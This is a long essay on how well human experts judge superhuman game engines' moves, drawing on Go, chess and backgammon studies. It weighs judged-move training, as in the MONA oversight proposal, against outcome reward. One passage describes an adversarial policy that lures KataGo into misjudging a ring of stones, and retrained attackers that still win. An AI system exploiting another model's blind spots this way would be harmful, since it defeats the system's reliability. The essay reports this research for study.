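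For the second game, Shin Jin-seo chose a long, well-studied opening sequence that filled much of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He won by 4.5 points, though at one stage he thought he was losing. In the third game, he avoided fights, built up territory and won by 11.5 points.

These margins allow a rough estimate of the gap between Shin and KataGo. If Shin started the second game 18.5 points ahead and finished 4.5 ahead, he lost 14 points, or about a tenth of a point for each of his roughly 145 moves. In the third game he lost only about 7 points. In calm positions and with plenty of time, then, the best human lost very little per move compared with an engine. But this estimate covers only the moves Shin chose himself, while he was avoiding the complicated positions in which his judgment would have been least reliable,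 so it doesn't show how well he could have graded KataGo's moves.

Three games are also too few to tell who would win a longer match on these terms. In an interview with 김 (2026), *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신*, Shin said he didn't think he had "won" and that games without a handicap were still too hard for a human.

Shin's reaction to the third move was quite different from the broadcasters' reaction to move 37. He was shocked, but there is no report that he thought KataGo had made a mistake. According to the Guangzhou paper, when an engine starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, opponents now feel almost certain that it has a follow-up ready. That is sensible against a player that rarely errs. But a rater who thinks this way will approve nearly every move, so the program will learn nothing from the approval.

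### Groups that KataGo misreads

*'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) reports that Shin was the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called him the first human to defeat it, but Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur, had won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program in 2023, without a handicap or a computer's help during play.

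Pelrine used a trick that a computer had found. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program against a fixed copy of KataGo and rewarded it for winning. Although the program didn't play Go well overall, it learned to lure KataGo into forming a ring of connected stones and then surround it from outside. KataGo's network evaluated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. The attacking program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

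KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training, which helped against the original attack. Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers, one of which beat the updated version in 91 percent of games. Repeated rounds of attack and retraining didn't fix the problem, nor did switching to a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. KataGo's latest major release also supports transformers, but those results give little reason to expect transformers alone to remove the weakness. Shin doesn't seem to have used the trick, since accounts of his two wins describe ordinary territorial play.

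A competent player watching one of these games can count the ring's remaining liberties, the empty points next to it that keep it from being captured, and see that KataGo must defend. If KataGo plays elsewhere, a player who calls the move a mistake is right, even though the program rarely errs in normal games. A rater who has learned to trust every strange move will approve the blunder. The 1 percent in the calculation above is an average over all positions, so a rater who knows where an engine tends to fail can put the chance of an error much higher in those positions.

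## Which computer moves in chess did experts misread, and in which direction?

DeepMind has likened the chess games of AlphaZero, which learned from self-play alone, to move 37. AlphaZero repeatedly gave up pawns and pieces for advantages that took many moves to appear, and it beat Stockfish this way. Chess experts mostly admired these sacrifices, while Stockfish misjudged them. The usual example of the opposite error, giving a computer too much credit, is Garry Kasparov's 1997 match against IBM's Deep Blue, but that story is less certain than it sounds.

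### A bishop for a pawn

Chess players measure material in pawns. A knight or a bishop is worth about three, a rook five and a queen nine. A sacrifice gives up material for something harder to count, such as a trapped enemy king. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) reported in *AlphaZero*, a summary of their *Science* paper, that AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish. They noted that it would give up material early for gains that came much later.

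Stockfish and AlphaZero evaluated positions differently, as Sadler and Regan explain in *Game Changer* (2019). The Stockfish of that time added up hundreds of hand-chosen features, such as material and the mobility of the pieces, and scored a position by the best line it found for both sides. AlphaZero's network estimated the expected score, with a win worth 1 and a draw ½, and its search averaged these estimates over all the lines it examined. Suppose Black has 20 plausible continuations, of which 19 lose and one draws. Stockfish's method gives 0.00, a level position, as soon as the search finds the drawing line, while an average stays in White's favor until the search has concentrated on that line. Sadler and Regan were struck by how often Stockfish gave 0.00. That score is accurate if Black will find the drawing line, but it doesn't reflect how easily Black could go wrong.

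Mackenzie, a chess blogger, went move by move through the ninth of the ten games that DeepMind published in December 2017. (Squares are named by column, a to h, and row, 1 to 8, counted from White's side.) AlphaZero, playing White, had already moved its king to e3, near the middle of the board, where blocked pawns kept it safe. Material was level after Black's 29th move. AlphaZero then took a pawn on g6 with a bishop, although another pawn could recapture. Stockfish, playing Black, first took a knight with its own bishop, White's queen recaptured, and then Black's pawn took the bishop on g6. White had lost a bishop and a knight in exchange for a bishop and a pawn.

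AlphaZero next pushed a pawn to f5, where either of two black pawns could take it. Either capture would have let White's queen and rook break in and win, so Stockfish didn't take the pawn. Two moves later, AlphaZero advanced it to f6. Black's last bishop now had almost nowhere to go behind its own pawns, and Black's queen and rook could not safely move either. Mackenzie thinks the bishop was worth only a pawn in the endgame that followed.

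| Move | What happened | White's deficit, in pawns |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | Black's pawn captures the bishop | 2 |
| 39 | The players exchange queens | 2 |
| 42 | White's king wins a second pawn | 1 |
| 52 | White wins a third pawn and Black resigns | 0 |

By the usual piece values, White was only level in material when Black resigned, 22 moves after the sacrifice. A rater who judged by material would have preferred Black for almost all of those moves.

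To find out when an engine would start to favor White, Mackenzie gave the position before the sacrifice to an older engine, Rybka. Searching eight moves ahead, Rybka rated the game exactly level. Mackenzie then restarted Rybka from move 37, and after searching another seven or eight moves ahead it gave White an edge of 0.4 pawns. The two searches together covered about 15 moves, which Mackenzie guesses was further than Stockfish could search in its one minute per move.

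Mackenzie wrongly says that AlphaZero managed this by playing hundreds of random games from each position. Its developers told Sadler and Regan that during a match it relies on its value network and does not play games out to the end.

AlphaZero's win also doesn't prove that the sacrifice was the best move, or even a winning one. Stockfish may have missed a better defense for Black later, in which case the 0.00 evaluation at move 30 was correct and the losing errors came afterward.

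### Who misjudged the sacrifices

In *AlphaZero Chess*, Doggers collected the first reactions of eight top grandmasters, who were playing a tournament in London when the news broke. None of them called a sacrifice a mistake. Michael Adams thought the two games he had seen were spectacular. Maxime Vachier-Lagrave said that in most of the games Stockfish had evaluated its position as fine for about 20 moves before it quickly fell apart.

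The experts' doubts were about the match between AlphaZero and Stockfish. Hikaru Nakamura objected that AlphaZero had far more powerful hardware, and Levon Aronian was unsure about the conditions. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, complained about the fixed time of one minute per move and said that Stockfish had too little memory for its settings. A later 1,000-game match addressed most of these objections. McGourty (2018), in *AlphaZero really is that good*, reported that Stockfish ran in a powerful configuration and managed its own time, with three hours per game. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, but lost with a thirtieth.

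Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster who studied thousands of the games, greatly admired them. According to McGourty, he said of one sacrifice that he didn't think he had ever seen a tactic like it. Kasparov was pleased that AlphaZero's style resembled his own. *Game changer*, Keene's (2019) review of Sadler and Regan's book, lists aggression, sacrifices and a safe king as features the two styles share.

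Chess players' familiarity with daring sacrifices probably explains much of the difference from Go. They have celebrated such sacrifices for generations, whereas AlphaGo's shoulder hit on the fifth line broke a rule of thumb that Go professionals trusted. Sadler and Regan could compare AlphaZero's ideas with similar ones from games by Magnus Carlsen and Judit Polgar.

The closest thing to a human misjudgment in these sources is Sadler's comment on a game that he and Regan call "Endgame class". AlphaZero, playing Black, had a pawn on a3, deep in White's territory, which Sadler considered one of Black's strongest assets. He expected AlphaZero to exchange a bishop for a knight and then attack the white pawn on a2. Instead, AlphaZero let White's knight leave the center and take the a3 pawn on move 33, and meanwhile pushed its pawns on the other side of the board until White's king could barely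 move. AlphaZero took the a2 pawn on move 50, and White's position was lost by move 57. Sadler wrote that the plan took him completely by surprise, but that his own plan probably wasn't bad. He had overvalued the a3 pawn, but he didn't call AlphaZero's decision to give it up a mistake.

Yoshiharu Habu, a shogi champion, said that some of AlphaZero's moves, such as moving the king to the center of the board, went against shogi theory and seemed dangerous from a human perspective.

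These opinions have the same weakness as the later praise for move 37, since everyone who gave one knew that AlphaZero had won. No source reports that anyone showed grandmasters the position after the bishop sacrifice, without the result, and asked which side they preferred. The published games were also unrepresentative. AlphaZero won 28 of its first 100 games against Stockfish and drew the rest, but all ten that DeepMind published at the time were wins. In the longer match 839 games were draws, and a sacrifice that leads only to a draw is unlikely to become famous. This evidence therefore supports neither the claim that experts took AlphaZero's sacrifices for blunders nor the claim that they would have approved of them in advance.

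Stockfish is the clearer case because its evaluations didn't depend on the game's result. If it had been the rater and had scored the bishop sacrifice and several quieter moves at 0.00, its scores would not have trained a program to avoid the sacrifice or to prefer it over the quieter moves.

### What people call brilliant

Admiration for AlphaZero's sacrifices fits a broader pattern. Zaidi and Guerzhoy (2024), in *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess*, studied 8,574 games that Lichess users had annotated. The users had marked 820 moves as brilliant with two exclamation points. Zaidi and Guerzhoy evaluated the moves with Leela Chess Zero, a very strong engine that learned from self-play, and Maia, which imitates human players, in this case at about good club level.

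When Maia examined only ten positions, it rated the brilliant moves very low. Its estimates rose as it searched further, but even after 100,000 positions they stayed well below Leela's. Zaidi and Guerzhoy trained a neural network on features of both programs' searches, and it distinguished brilliant moves from others with 79 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A simpler model given just the chance of winning before and after the move, as estimated by the deepest searches, reached only 61 percent, so people evidently mean more by "brilliant" than "very good".

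They also lowered Maia's evaluation of each move to the minimum and left the other inputs unchanged. The network's brilliance score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by an average of 0.026. The effect is small, but it suggests that a move seems more brilliant if a weaker player would have underrated it.

This doesn't show that people recognize such moves in advance. The annotators were anonymous Lichess users rather than experts, and when annotating a finished game they could see how it continued and check the moves with an engine. Strong moves that nobody came to understand were also unlikely to get exclamation points, so the sample probably leaves out the moves that people misread most persistently.

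### The bug in game 1

When Kasparov played Deep Blue in New York in May 1997, he was the world champion and his rating had just reached an all-time high of 2820, according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*. He won the first game but lost the match 3½ to 2½. On its 44th and last move of game 1, Deep Blue moved a rook to d1 for no apparent reason, and its team resigned after Kasparov's reply. A bug had made Deep Blue choose the move at random, but in the popular story, Kasparov decided that only a machine with extraordinary foresight could have had a purpose for it, and this unnerved him for the rest of the match.

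There is good evidence for the bug. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's engineers, described it to Nate Silver for *The Signal and the Noise*, and again in a radio report, Foo's *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (2014). He said Deep Blue had been working on a move that would prolong the game and switched at the last second to a really bad one.

The evidence that the move impressed Kasparov is much weaker. Campbell had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night trying to find the logic in it, but Campbell called his explanation of its effect on Kasparov a theory and said he didn't know whether it was true. Kasparov told Foo, through his aide Mig Greengard, that the idea was ridiculous and that the move had no effect on his later play. He had an obvious motive to deny it, but his denial is at least first-hand.

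The most quoted detail is that Kasparov took the move for "a sign of superior intelligence." Boyd credits these words to Silver, while Chess Daily News reports that Campbell said them to Silver. Neither presents them as Kasparov's own words.

Finley's article confuses two moves. It calls the bug move a sacrifice, places it at the end of game 1 or the beginning of game 2, and quotes grandmaster Yasser Seirawan on an "incredibly refined move" by a player defending while ahead. Deep Blue was losing when the bug occurred, so Seirawan must have been talking about a move in game 2.

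Accounts of game 1 don't suggest much awe either. The University of Alberta (1997) reported that many spectators and experts began to predict a rout by Kasparov. The Independent's chess columnist thought Kasparov's advanced pawns were always going to win. The columnist did wonder whether Deep Blue had looked unusually far ahead, but was referring to an ingenious maneuver that started on move 25.

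### The move that Kasparov thought was human

Greengard told Foo that the real shock came in game 2, when Kasparov set a trap that had always worked on computers. At move 36, Deep Blue could have brought its queen forward and won two pawns, but that would have given Kasparov counterplay. Instead it exchanged a pair of pawns, then moved its bishop to e4, which shut down nearly all of Kasparov's chances. Kasparov thought this was too subtle for a computer and hinted that a person had intervened.

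Kasparov was right that the move was good. ChessBase's *Deep Blue's cheating move* reports that analysis by modern engines did not contradict Deep Blue's choice. If he was wrong, it was in suspecting that a human had found the move. Those engines are much stronger than Deep Blue, so their analysis can't prove that Deep Blue found it unaided, but a program can evidently choose that move without human help.

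A better example of giving the computer too much credit came at the end of the same game. Kasparov resigned after Deep Blue's 45th move, and the next morning his friends told him that he could have forced a draw with perpetual check, a series of checks that the other king can't escape. Deep Blue had apparently made this possible a move earlier by putting its king on the wrong square. Greengard thinks Kasparov didn't believe the computer would allow a draw, although he might have tried for one against a human. Campbell gives the same explanation, and their agreement is more convincing because they disagree about the bug.

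But Kasparov may have missed a very difficult draw. A contributor to *Deep Blue*, a thread on a computer-chess forum, recalled that several people spent all night with every computer they had to convince everyone that the position was drawn. It may not even have been a draw. Blay writes in *Some questions after move 37* that, according to modern computer analysis, Deep Blue was winning, though he doesn't name the engine. If that analysis is right, Kasparov judged the position correctly when he resigned.

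After the match, Kasparov called game 2 the crucial one and said he had never recovered from it. He drew the next three games and lost the last.

### Endings that computers have solved

Nobody can settle the argument about Kasparov's resignation by looking up the answer, because too many pieces were on the board. An endgame tablebase gives the exact result of perfect play (win, loss or draw), but only for positions with a given small number of pieces. A computer builds it by working backward, marking every checkmate, then every position from which a player can force one, and so on until it has covered every possible position with that many pieces.

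An early tablebase showed how far a grandmaster could be from perfect play in an ending that textbooks called a win. In the late 1970s, the computer scientist Ken Thompson used it to defend with a king and rook against Walter Browne, a six-time US champion, who had a king and queen. Perfect play would have won within 31 moves from the starting position. Browne had 50, because a chess game can end in a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. After 45 moves he saw that he wouldn't make it. He studied the ending, tried again from a different position, and captured the rook on the 50th move.

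Browne knew that the queen should win but was wrong about how to play the position. Experts were wrong about the result itself in the ending of two bishops against a knight. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defensive setup for the knight, and for more than a century chess players believed that it held the draw. Thompson's tablebase showed in 1983 that the bishops can break it down and win from almost every starting position, though this can take up to 66 moves. The experts had underrated the bishops because the win was longer than anyone could work out. In practice they were less wrong, since a win that takes more than 50 moves may not count.

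### When players make mistakes

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used tablebases to measure human error. They collected positions with at most six pieces from about 200 million amateur games on an internet chess server and about a million tournament games by top players. After excluding positions that were already lost, they had 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by top players. They counted a move as a blunder only if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

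An engine may rank one move above another even when both lead to the same result, which makes it hard to call the second an error. This definition avoids that problem, but it is lenient. If the queen was still winning in theory after each of Browne's moves in the first attempt, he made no blunders by this standard.

The best predictor of a blunder was the share of the available moves that were blunders, which Anderson and colleagues call the blunder potential, β. A player who chose at random would blunder with probability β. They found that a simple model describes real players fairly well. If a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder, the chance of a blunder is

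β / (c − (c − 1)β)

The best fit was c ≈ 15 for the amateurs and c ≈ 100 for the top players, which gives these blunder rates:

| Share of moves that are blunders | Amateurs | Top players |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 37.5% | 8.3% |

A position's blunder potential is the share of its possible moves that are wrong. Consistent with this model, players rated 2700, who are among the best in the world, blundered more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than amateurs rated 1200 did at 0.3. Among the amateurs, raising the blunder potential by 0.2 affected the blunder rate more than a difference of 600 rating points did.

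Anderson and colleagues then tried to predict which decisions were blunders, using a sample in which half were. Measures of the position's difficulty gave 75 percent accuracy, while the players' ratings gave 55 percent and the time left on the clock gave 53 percent. When they compared players in exactly the same position, accuracy from the rating alone rose to 62 percent.

In several common positions, stronger amateurs blundered more often than weaker ones. In the examples that Anderson and colleagues show, the player to move had a forced win and could do no worse than draw, and so had no reason to give up the win on purpose. They don't explain why the stronger players blundered more. If raters behave the same way, replacing a rater with a stronger player could make the scores worse in some positions even while improving them on average.

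The amateurs had three minutes each for the whole game. Their blunder rate hardly changed as long as they had more than about 10 seconds left, and rose steeply only when they had less. Players who spent longer on a move blundered more, presumably because they slowed down when they didn't know what to do. A rater's hesitation might therefore be a warning that the score is unreliable. These games were very fast, however, so they provide little evidence about what an hour of study would do.

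Anderson and colleagues also tested whether people can tell where others will go wrong. In an online quiz, they showed visitors from chess forums two positions, with the players' ratings and remaining time, and asked in which one White had blundered. About 720 people gave about 6,000 answers, and 69 percent were right. The prediction program got 79 percent, but it used the blunder potential calculated from the tablebase, which contains the right answer for every move. No rater has that information in an unsolved position.

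## How do players trained on judged moves compare with players trained on results?

Experts' misjudgments of a program's moves show that experts can be wrong, but not how much strength a program would lose by learning from them. Training experiments can measure that loss if they distinguish three ways of learning. In imitation, a program learns to choose the move an expert chose. With judged moves, it learns from an expert's scores, which can be high even for a move the expert would never have played. With outcome reward, it learns from who won. Most published experiments compare imitation with outcome reward. This comparison puts the expert at a disadvantage, because imitation counts every departure from the expert's choice as an error, even a move the expert would have liked.

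### One expert's scores

The closest tests come from backgammon. Two players roll dice to move their checkers in opposite directions along a track of 24 points, and the first to take all their checkers off the board wins. A checker alone on a point is called a blot, and an opponent who lands on it sends it back to the start. Each turn allows several hundred combinations of roll and move, so programs in the 1980s couldn't search far ahead and had to judge positions by how they looked, as people do.

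Tesauro and Sejnowski, in *A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon*, trained a network on moves that Tesauro, a strong player, had scored himself. He went through 3,202 positions, each with a dice roll, and scored moves from −100 (worst) to +100 (best). He left most of the legal moves unscored because there were too many. Since an unscored move was more likely to be bad than good, the training program skipped most of them and gave each of the rest a random score between −65 and +35. The network learned to predict the scores, and in a game it played the legal move with the highest predicted score.

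This is nearly foresight approval, because Tesauro scored each move by how good he thought it was, and the training used no game results and passed no credit from later moves to earlier ones. The best network won 59 percent of its games against Gammontool, a program from Sun Microsystems. For comparison, Tesauro later wrote in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* that beginners win about 40 percent of games against Gammontool, decent intermediate players 60 percent and experts 75 percent.

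The network played well below the level of Tesauro, its teacher. It beat him by 11 games to 9, but Tesauro and Sejnowski attributed this to lucky dice. The network made at least one serious blunder in nine of the 20 games and still won five of those nine. They expected it to win 35 to 40 percent of the games in a longer match.

At least one of the network's errors did not come from Tesauro's judgment. An earlier version piled checkers onto points it already held. Tesauro and Sejnowski found that a single input represented both occupying a new point, which is often excellent, and adding to an old one, which often isn't, so the network had learned to score both highly. When they gave the two cases separate inputs, the piling stopped. When they removed the hand-made features, extra inputs that described things such as the danger of a blot being hit, the win rate fell to 41 percent. Training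 on half as many positions made no measurable difference.

Tesauro scored a fixed collection of positions in advance. In MONA, the rater scores the agent's own actions, so the first tall pile of checkers would have earned a low score and the network would have learned to stop building them. Tesauro's experiment therefore tests a weaker form of human judgment than Farquhar and colleagues propose.

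### From scores to choices

Tesauro soon stopped using scores. In *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*, he argued that experts in many fields don't think in absolute scores, and that scoring every alternative takes far too long. Recording what the expert plays is easier. He recorded several hundred games in which he played both sides, and taught a network to prefer the move he had chosen over each of the other legal moves.

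Networks trained on these comparisons won 64 percent of their games against Gammontool, while networks that learned from the same games to score each move separately won 59 percent. Against Tesauro, they won 42 and about 35 percent. The comparison networks also blundered less, and Tesauro could usually see why they had gone wrong. Both kinds of network learned from the same person's choices, so that person's judgment can't explain the difference. The comparison networks also used a different description of the board, but the result is some reason to ask a rater which of two moves is better instead of asking for a score for each.

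With this change, however, the training had become imitation. Tesauro's next program, Neurogammon, also learned by imitation, using a database of recorded expert games (Tesauro, *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, 1995). *Neurogammon Wins Computer Olympiad* (Tesauro, 1989) reports that the program won all five of its matches in London that year and became the first learning program to win a tournament.

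### The same inputs, with results instead of experts

Tesauro then tried to do without the expert. His new network estimated White's chance of winning, P, from the position on the board. It played both sides, always choosing the move with the best estimate for the player whose turn it was. After each move t, a method called temporal difference learning changed the network's weights by

α · (P(t+1) − P(t)) · the sum over k = 1, …, t of λ^(t−k) · ∇P(k)

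The middle factor is the surprise, the amount by which the estimate changed from one position to the next. The gradient ∇P(k) shows how to change the weights to raise the estimate for position k, α sets the size of the change, and λ sets how far back the correction reaches. Tesauro used λ = 0.7, so a surprise corrects the estimate from three moves earlier at 34 percent of full strength and the estimate from ten moves earlier at 3 percent. At the end of the game, the result, 1 or 0, replaces P(t+1). Over many games, the results first correct the estimates for late positions, and those estimates then correct earlier ones.

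So the network receives a signal at every move, although all the information comes from who won the game. MONA rules out such a signal because the estimate at t+1 depends on what happened after the move.

With its random starting weights, the network won about 1 percent of its games against Gammontool, and its first games against itself could last thousands of moves. Tesauro expected little from it. He also trained networks with the same inputs on expert choices in more than 15,000 positions, so the two training methods can be compared using the same description of the board. The table lists the results alongside those of his other programs.

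| Network | What it learned from | Hand-made features? | Wins against Gammontool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesauro and Sejnowski's network | Scores for moves | No | 41% |
| Tesauro and Sejnowski's network | Scores for moves | Yes | 59% |
| Expert-preference network | Expert choices | No | 59.4% |
| Neurogammon | Expert choices | Yes | 65% |
| Self-play network | Results | No | 66.2% |
| Self-play network | Results | Yes | 73% |

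The best self-play network without features won 55 percent of 10,000 games against the best expert-preference network. It also won 50 percent against Neurogammon, which did have features. A larger self-play network with Neurogammon's features won nearly 60 percent against Neurogammon and became the basis of TD-Gammon.

A result of 55 to 45 is a clear but modest win, and the two networks learned from very different amounts of data. The best self-play network trained on 200,000 games. At 50 to 60 moves per game, that is at least 10 million positions, more than 600 times as many as the experts supplied. Some of the advantage of learning from results may simply be that there is more data, because self-play produces results without needing experts to judge the moves.

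Tesauro suggested another explanation, which doesn't depend on experts choosing badly. The expert-preference networks had learned an expert style of building walls of checkers to block the opponent, which often leads to complicated positions that the networks couldn't evaluate. The self-play networks preferred to race and to fight over single checkers, and they had at least learned to handle the resulting positions. A blocking move can therefore be the best move for an expert but a poor one for a network that will misplay the positions that follow. A rater who predicts how the game will go if the agent keeps playing would rate that move low, while a rater who imagines taking over would rate it high. The safest form of MONA approval relies on the second kind of rater, so it would repeat the problem.

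TD-Gammon became much stronger than these early networks. In late 1991, version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading players, about a quarter of a point per game. Version 2.1 lost by a single point over 40 games to Bill Robertie, a former world champion. Tesauro concluded that self-play had greatly surpassed training on expert examples. But the later versions also looked a move further ahead, and all versions learned from results with the help of features that encoded experts' concepts.

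### What TD-Gammon taught the experts

Backgammon experts learned from TD-Gammon that they had been wrong about some things, and the best-known case is the opening. For about 30 years, nearly every expert who opened with a roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 used the 1 to "slot", which means leaving a lone checker exposed on a valuable point in the hope of covering it next turn. In 1992, Robertie published an analysis by TD-Gammon that favored the "split", which instead moves one of the two rearmost checkers forward by one point. Some top players tried the split and won tournaments with it. Tesauro wrote that by 1995 the slot had almost vanished from tournament play.

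The analysis was a rollout, in which a program plays each candidate position to the end thousands of times with different dice and compares the average results. Later programs repeated the rollouts, and the results were more favorable to the old experts. The table shows Keith's rollouts with the program GNU Backgammon, from *Backgammon Openings* (2006). The last column gives the average gain from the better play in points, where an ordinary win is worth one point.

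| Opening roll | Experts' former choice | Better play in the rollouts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-1 | Slot | Slot | 0.0043 |
| 4-1 | Slot | Split | 0.0087 |
| 5-1 | Slot | Split | 0.0087 |
| 5-2 | Bring two checkers down from the midpoint | Split, and bring one down | 0.0055 |
| 5-3 | Bring two checkers down from the midpoint | Occupy the three-point | 0.0596 |

With 2-1, the old choice came out ahead, and Keith reports that most experts had gone back to it. With 4-1, the gap had been shrinking as programs improved. The experts had followed TD-Gammon on all three rolls, and on 2-1 they probably followed it into a slightly worse move. Hardly anybody could have noticed this at the table, because the wrong move loses only about one point for every 230 games that open with 2-1.

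Experts could also agree and be wrong. When Robertie asked 16 of them about 5-2 in 1984, all 16 chose the play that ranked second in the rollouts, though the mistake was tiny. The common choice for 5-3 in the 1970s was a mistake about ten times as large, but players began to abandon it in the 1980s, before TD-Gammon existed, and the author Phillip Martyn had argued against it in 1976. So experts can correct a substantial error by themselves, given time.

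A larger error occurred in the final of the 1988 backgammon World Cup. Joe Sylvester, then the world's highest-rated player, rolled a double 4 and made what looked like the obvious play. Three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon rated advancing his two rear checkers higher, and its rollout estimated that this play was better by nearly a tenth of a point. This evidence is weaker because the same program suggested the play and checked it, although experts at the time trusted its rollouts more than any other method. Unlike in the imitation experiments, people actually approved a move here, and their error was to approve one that was good but not the best. They had no reason to consider the alternative, because no person would have proposed it. A rater who scored both plays might still have recognized the better one.

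### AlphaGo's policy before and after self-play

In Go, one comparison seems to show a large advantage for learning from results. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo's self-play policy, playing without search, won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program. The previous best result for a network that only imitated people was 11 percent.

But the 11 percent comes from an older network, which four of AlphaGo's designers described in 2015. AlphaGo's own imitation policy, also playing without search, won 55 percent of its games against Pachi in a separate tournament, even though Pachi simulated 400,000 games per move instead of 100,000. The fair comparison is the direct match between AlphaGo's two policies, in which the self-play policy won more than 80 percent of the games.

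On the Elo scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. Raising a win rate from 11 to 85 percent against the same opponent is a gain of about 660 points, while winning 80 percent of a direct match corresponds to a lead of about 240. More than half of the apparent effect of self-play therefore comes from comparing two different imitation networks.

The remaining 240 points are good evidence because the self-play policy began as a copy of the imitation policy. Its extra training took only one day on 50 graphics processors, after three weeks of imitation on the same number. Training on results improved the policy quickly once it had learned the basics from people's games.

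Better imitation had also made the networks stronger. A version that saw only the simplest description of the board predicted 47.6 percent of the human moves and won a quarter of its games against AlphaGo's imitation policy. A larger version that predicted 55.9 percent won two-thirds. Learning to agree with strong players more often is a good way for a weak program to improve.

### AlphaGo Zero against a network that copied people

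With AlphaGo Zero, better prediction of human moves no longer went with stronger play. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained two networks of the same design for *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. One learned from the games of strong amateurs on an internet server, and the other from AlphaGo Zero's self-play. When tested on professional games, the network trained on human games predicted 54.3 percent of the moves, and the self-play network predicted 49 percent. Yet the self-play program, which started from random moves, was the stronger player within 24 hours.

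Agreement with professionals had become a poor measure of strength, but it still had some value, since a larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, matched their moves slightly more often (51.3 percent). AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals play, but later played previously unknown variations more often.

The experiment does not cleanly compare imitation with learning from results, because the network that copied human moves also learned to predict who had won the human games, which were all played by amateurs. The paper's text says the human-trained network was better at predicting the winners of professional games, but its appendix reports a lower error for the self-play network (0.177 versus 0.207).

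AlphaGo Zero's network learned its moves from the program's own search, which ran 1,600 simulations for each position in about 0.4 seconds and played far better than the network alone. In tests of the final version, the network was rated 3,055 without the search and 5,185 with it. As the network improved, the search that trained it improved too, which a human rater can't match. The two networks therefore differed mainly in whether the target for each move came from an amateur player or from a search guided by the results of self-play.

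Starting from human games need not hold a program back for long. AlphaGo Master used much the same method as AlphaGo Zero but also drew on human games and hand-made features, and it beat leading professionals 60–0 in online games. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human help, then beat Master by 89 games to 11, but both were far stronger than any person.

### Chess programs that learned from judgments

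*SentiMATE* (Kamlish, Bentata Chocron and McCarthy, 2019) is an unusual attempt to teach a chess engine from what people say about moves. It collected written commentary on chess games and trained one classifier to find remarks about the quality of a move and another to tell praise from criticism. Both were right more than 90 percent of the time. A third network learned to predict from the board alone whether a move would be praised, and the engine used these predictions to choose its moves.

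SentiMATE beat a player that moved at random. It also beat a reimplementation of DeepChess, a network that had learned to compare positions from the results of recorded games, when both programs looked only one move ahead. This is a rare case of training on judged moves doing better than training on results, but the level of play was very low and the opponent wasn't the original DeepChess. The commentary SentiMATE learned from also doesn't count as judgment in foresight, since people usually annotate finished games.

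In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish instead of humans to judge individual moves. For positions from 10 million Lichess games, Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds per legal move estimating the chance of winning after it, producing about 15 billion estimates. A network with 270 million parameters learned to predict these estimates, then played the move it predicted to be best, without searching ahead. It reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on Lichess. Its rating against other programs was only about 2300, and it remained weaker than Stockfish.

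This network was trained on forecasts made without regard to how the games in the database ended, and no credit passed between moves. That training is very close in form to MONA, and it produced a player better than nearly all humans. But the network's knowledge still came indirectly from game results. The forecasts came from a superhuman engine that searched ahead, and the engine's evaluation network had learned largely from data generated by Leela Chess Zero, which learned from the results of games against itself.

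A program trained by imitation can also become stronger than the players it imitates. In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained three networks to predict the moves of Lichess players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. The 1000 and 1300 networks played at about 1500 when they were set to favor their most likely moves. The 1500 network did not clearly surpass the players it imitated.

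Zhang and colleagues explain the gain as a majority vote. Suppose that 40 percent of players find the right move in a position and the other 60 percent split evenly among six different mistakes. Most players get it wrong, but the right move is still the most common choice, so a network that always plays the most common choice gets it right. The vote helps only when people's mistakes differ. If most players reject a move for the same reason, as Go players would reject a shoulder hit on the fifth line, the network will be even less likely to play it than they are. A panel of raters would likewise correct scattered mistakes but not shared ones.

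Training on a good judge's scores doesn't always produce a strong player. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained language models on chess puzzles with two kinds of reward. The sparse reward was 1 for the correct move and 0 for any other. The dense reward came from a network that estimated the chance of winning after the move, so a decent second choice earned partial credit. The dense reward often worked better, but every model stopped improving far below expert level. The researchers found evidence that the models understood too little about chess before this training, and that the rewards alone could not fix this.

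Both versions of the reward, including the sparse one, scored one move at a time, and neither depended on the result of a game. The experiment shows that graded judgments can teach more than right-or-wrong ones, but it doesn't compare judgments with results.

### The judge and the judging

AlphaGo Zero and the Stockfish-trained network were both trained with a target for every move, and both became very strong, so scoring moves one at a time does not by itself keep a program at the human level. If the scores were the true action values under perfect play, a player who always took the highest-scoring move would play perfectly.

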